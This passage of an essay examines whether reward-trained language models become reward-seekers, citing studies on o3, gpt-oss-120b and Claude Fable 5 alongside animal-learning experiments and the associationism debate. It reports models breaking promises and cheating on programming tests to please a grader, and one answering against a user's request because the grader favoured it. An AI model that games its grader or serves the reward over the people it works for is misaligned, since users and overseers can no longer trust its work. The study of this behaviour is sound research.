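Switching from the second belief to the first roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. The late version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents. Its behaviour therefore changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, not because the documents corrupted an honest model.

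Training a model to cheat had an even broader effect. After gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on programming tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results cover only a narrow range of mostly coding tasks, and the strength of the trend in o3 varied from task to task. The models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents made one authority more persuasive.

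*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, was a first attempt at replication. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find the effect. This doesn't overturn the o3 result, since the two models were trained differently, but it is evidence against assuming that rewards from a verifier always produce reward-seeking.

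Meinke (2026), who worked on both Apollo papers, is less cautious. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, he writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that considers faking a test result, but does the work properly because it expects the grader to notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. The worry is what the same model would do if it expected no grader.

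Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from Anthropic's models that supports his view. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited training environments differently from others, and this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. That is hard to explain if the model had only acquired habits that happened to score well.

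A model can therefore act on beliefs about what its grader rewards. This is a kind of anticipation, but it cannot lead to the disappointment seen in Crespi's rats, because the model never encounters the reward itself.

### Rewards a model can read

A reward described in the prompt is different because the model can at least read it. In one example, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number.

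Simply promising a model a tip seems to have much less effect. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered models tips or threatened them before asking difficult multiple-choice questions. Neither generally had a significant effect on accuracy, although the wording could raise or lower it on particular questions in ways that were hard to predict. Promising a tip is also a poor imitation of Crespi's experiment, because the model never receives the tip, while Crespi's rats had eaten the large reward many times before it shrank.

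Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) came closer in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B choose repeatedly between pairs of options with different payoffs, and included the full record of earlier payoffs in every prompt. As an example with invented numbers, suppose option A pays 30 on average and always appears beside an option that pays 20, while option B pays 60 and appears beside one that pays 70. If the experimenter then offers A against B, the right choice is B, but a learner with a *relative-value bias* leans towards A because A was the better option in its pair. People and animals often show this bias, and both models did too.

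The bias grew when the prompt made the comparison between payoffs more explicit, and disappeared when the researchers asked the models to estimate the expected payoffs. *Large Language Models Are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, a follow-up from the same year, reported the bias in more models and tasks, along with preliminary signs of it inside a model that had only been pretrained. Reward training is therefore probably not needed to produce it. These models are old, and a current one may work out the average payoffs instead.

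The bias in the choice experiments is closer to Crespi's effect than anything in the weight updates is. Unlike in GRPO, the earlier payoffs are in the model's context and change what it does next. But the models were comparing two options side by side, which is more like Bower's two alleys than Crespi's single one, and a bias that disappears on request doesn't look much like an emotional reaction.

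A closer version would be easy to run with two prompts. One would record an option that paid 10 on ten occasions and then 1 on five, and the other an option that paid 1 on all fifteen. In each, the model would choose between the recorded option and a new one with a stated payoff of 2. If the model averages the record, it will value the first prompt's option at 7 and choose it too often, the opposite of Crespi's depression effect. If it judges each payoff against the earlier ones, it will treat the recent 1s as losses and should choose the recorded option less often in the first prompt than in the second. The new option would need to be close enough in value to the recorded one that the model didn't choose it every time in both prompts.

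### Does AI vindicate associationism?

An older argument about how much simple learning from feedback can explain lies behind these comparisons. *Associationism* is the view that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations through experience, as Thorndike and Pavlov described. Rothschild argues that modern AI supports a modest version of it. Language models, image generators and game-playing programs all learn mainly by making a guess, measuring how far off it was and adjusting slightly. The success of these systems has undermined critics' earlier argument that such a mechanism was too weak to produce language or reasoning.

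Rothschild's claim is conditional on AI systems turning out to be good models of human learning. He grants that they train on far more data than any person encounters, and that their learning algorithms have no known biological counterpart. He also thinks that much of the networks' ability comes from their architecture, which goes well beyond anything the early associationists imagined.

Most of the learning that Rothschild describes is supervised, which means that the system compares its guess with a target. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the premise that animals learn this way. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature", he said in 2025, adding that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild accepts that nature doesn't provide labelled examples, but he suggests that brains may have found ways to turn experience into targets, much as pretraining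 does with text.

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, think behaviourism's influence on reinforcement learning has done harm. Behaviourists studied stimuli, responses and rewards, and deliberately left out what went on inside the learner. They believe reinforcement learning copied this omission, so it can't distinguish a system that has learned a rule from one that has memorised the right responses. They connect this to failures in combining familiar skills, such as mathematics models that couldn't chain two primary-school problems together.

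That evidence is weaker now because current models solve problems that require far longer chains of reasoning. In experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, reward training taught models to combine steps into new solutions, which also counts against it.

Eponon and colleagues' underlying complaint is stronger than the evidence for it. If an o3 version's developer and grader had always agreed, we couldn't tell from a complete record of its responses and rewards which one it was following. Højmark and colleagues had to change the model's beliefs to find out. But Eponon and colleagues go too far when they treat a reward-trained system as nothing more than parameters tuned to produce the right outputs. Although the update rule contains no description of a grader, Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of one and used it to earn reward.
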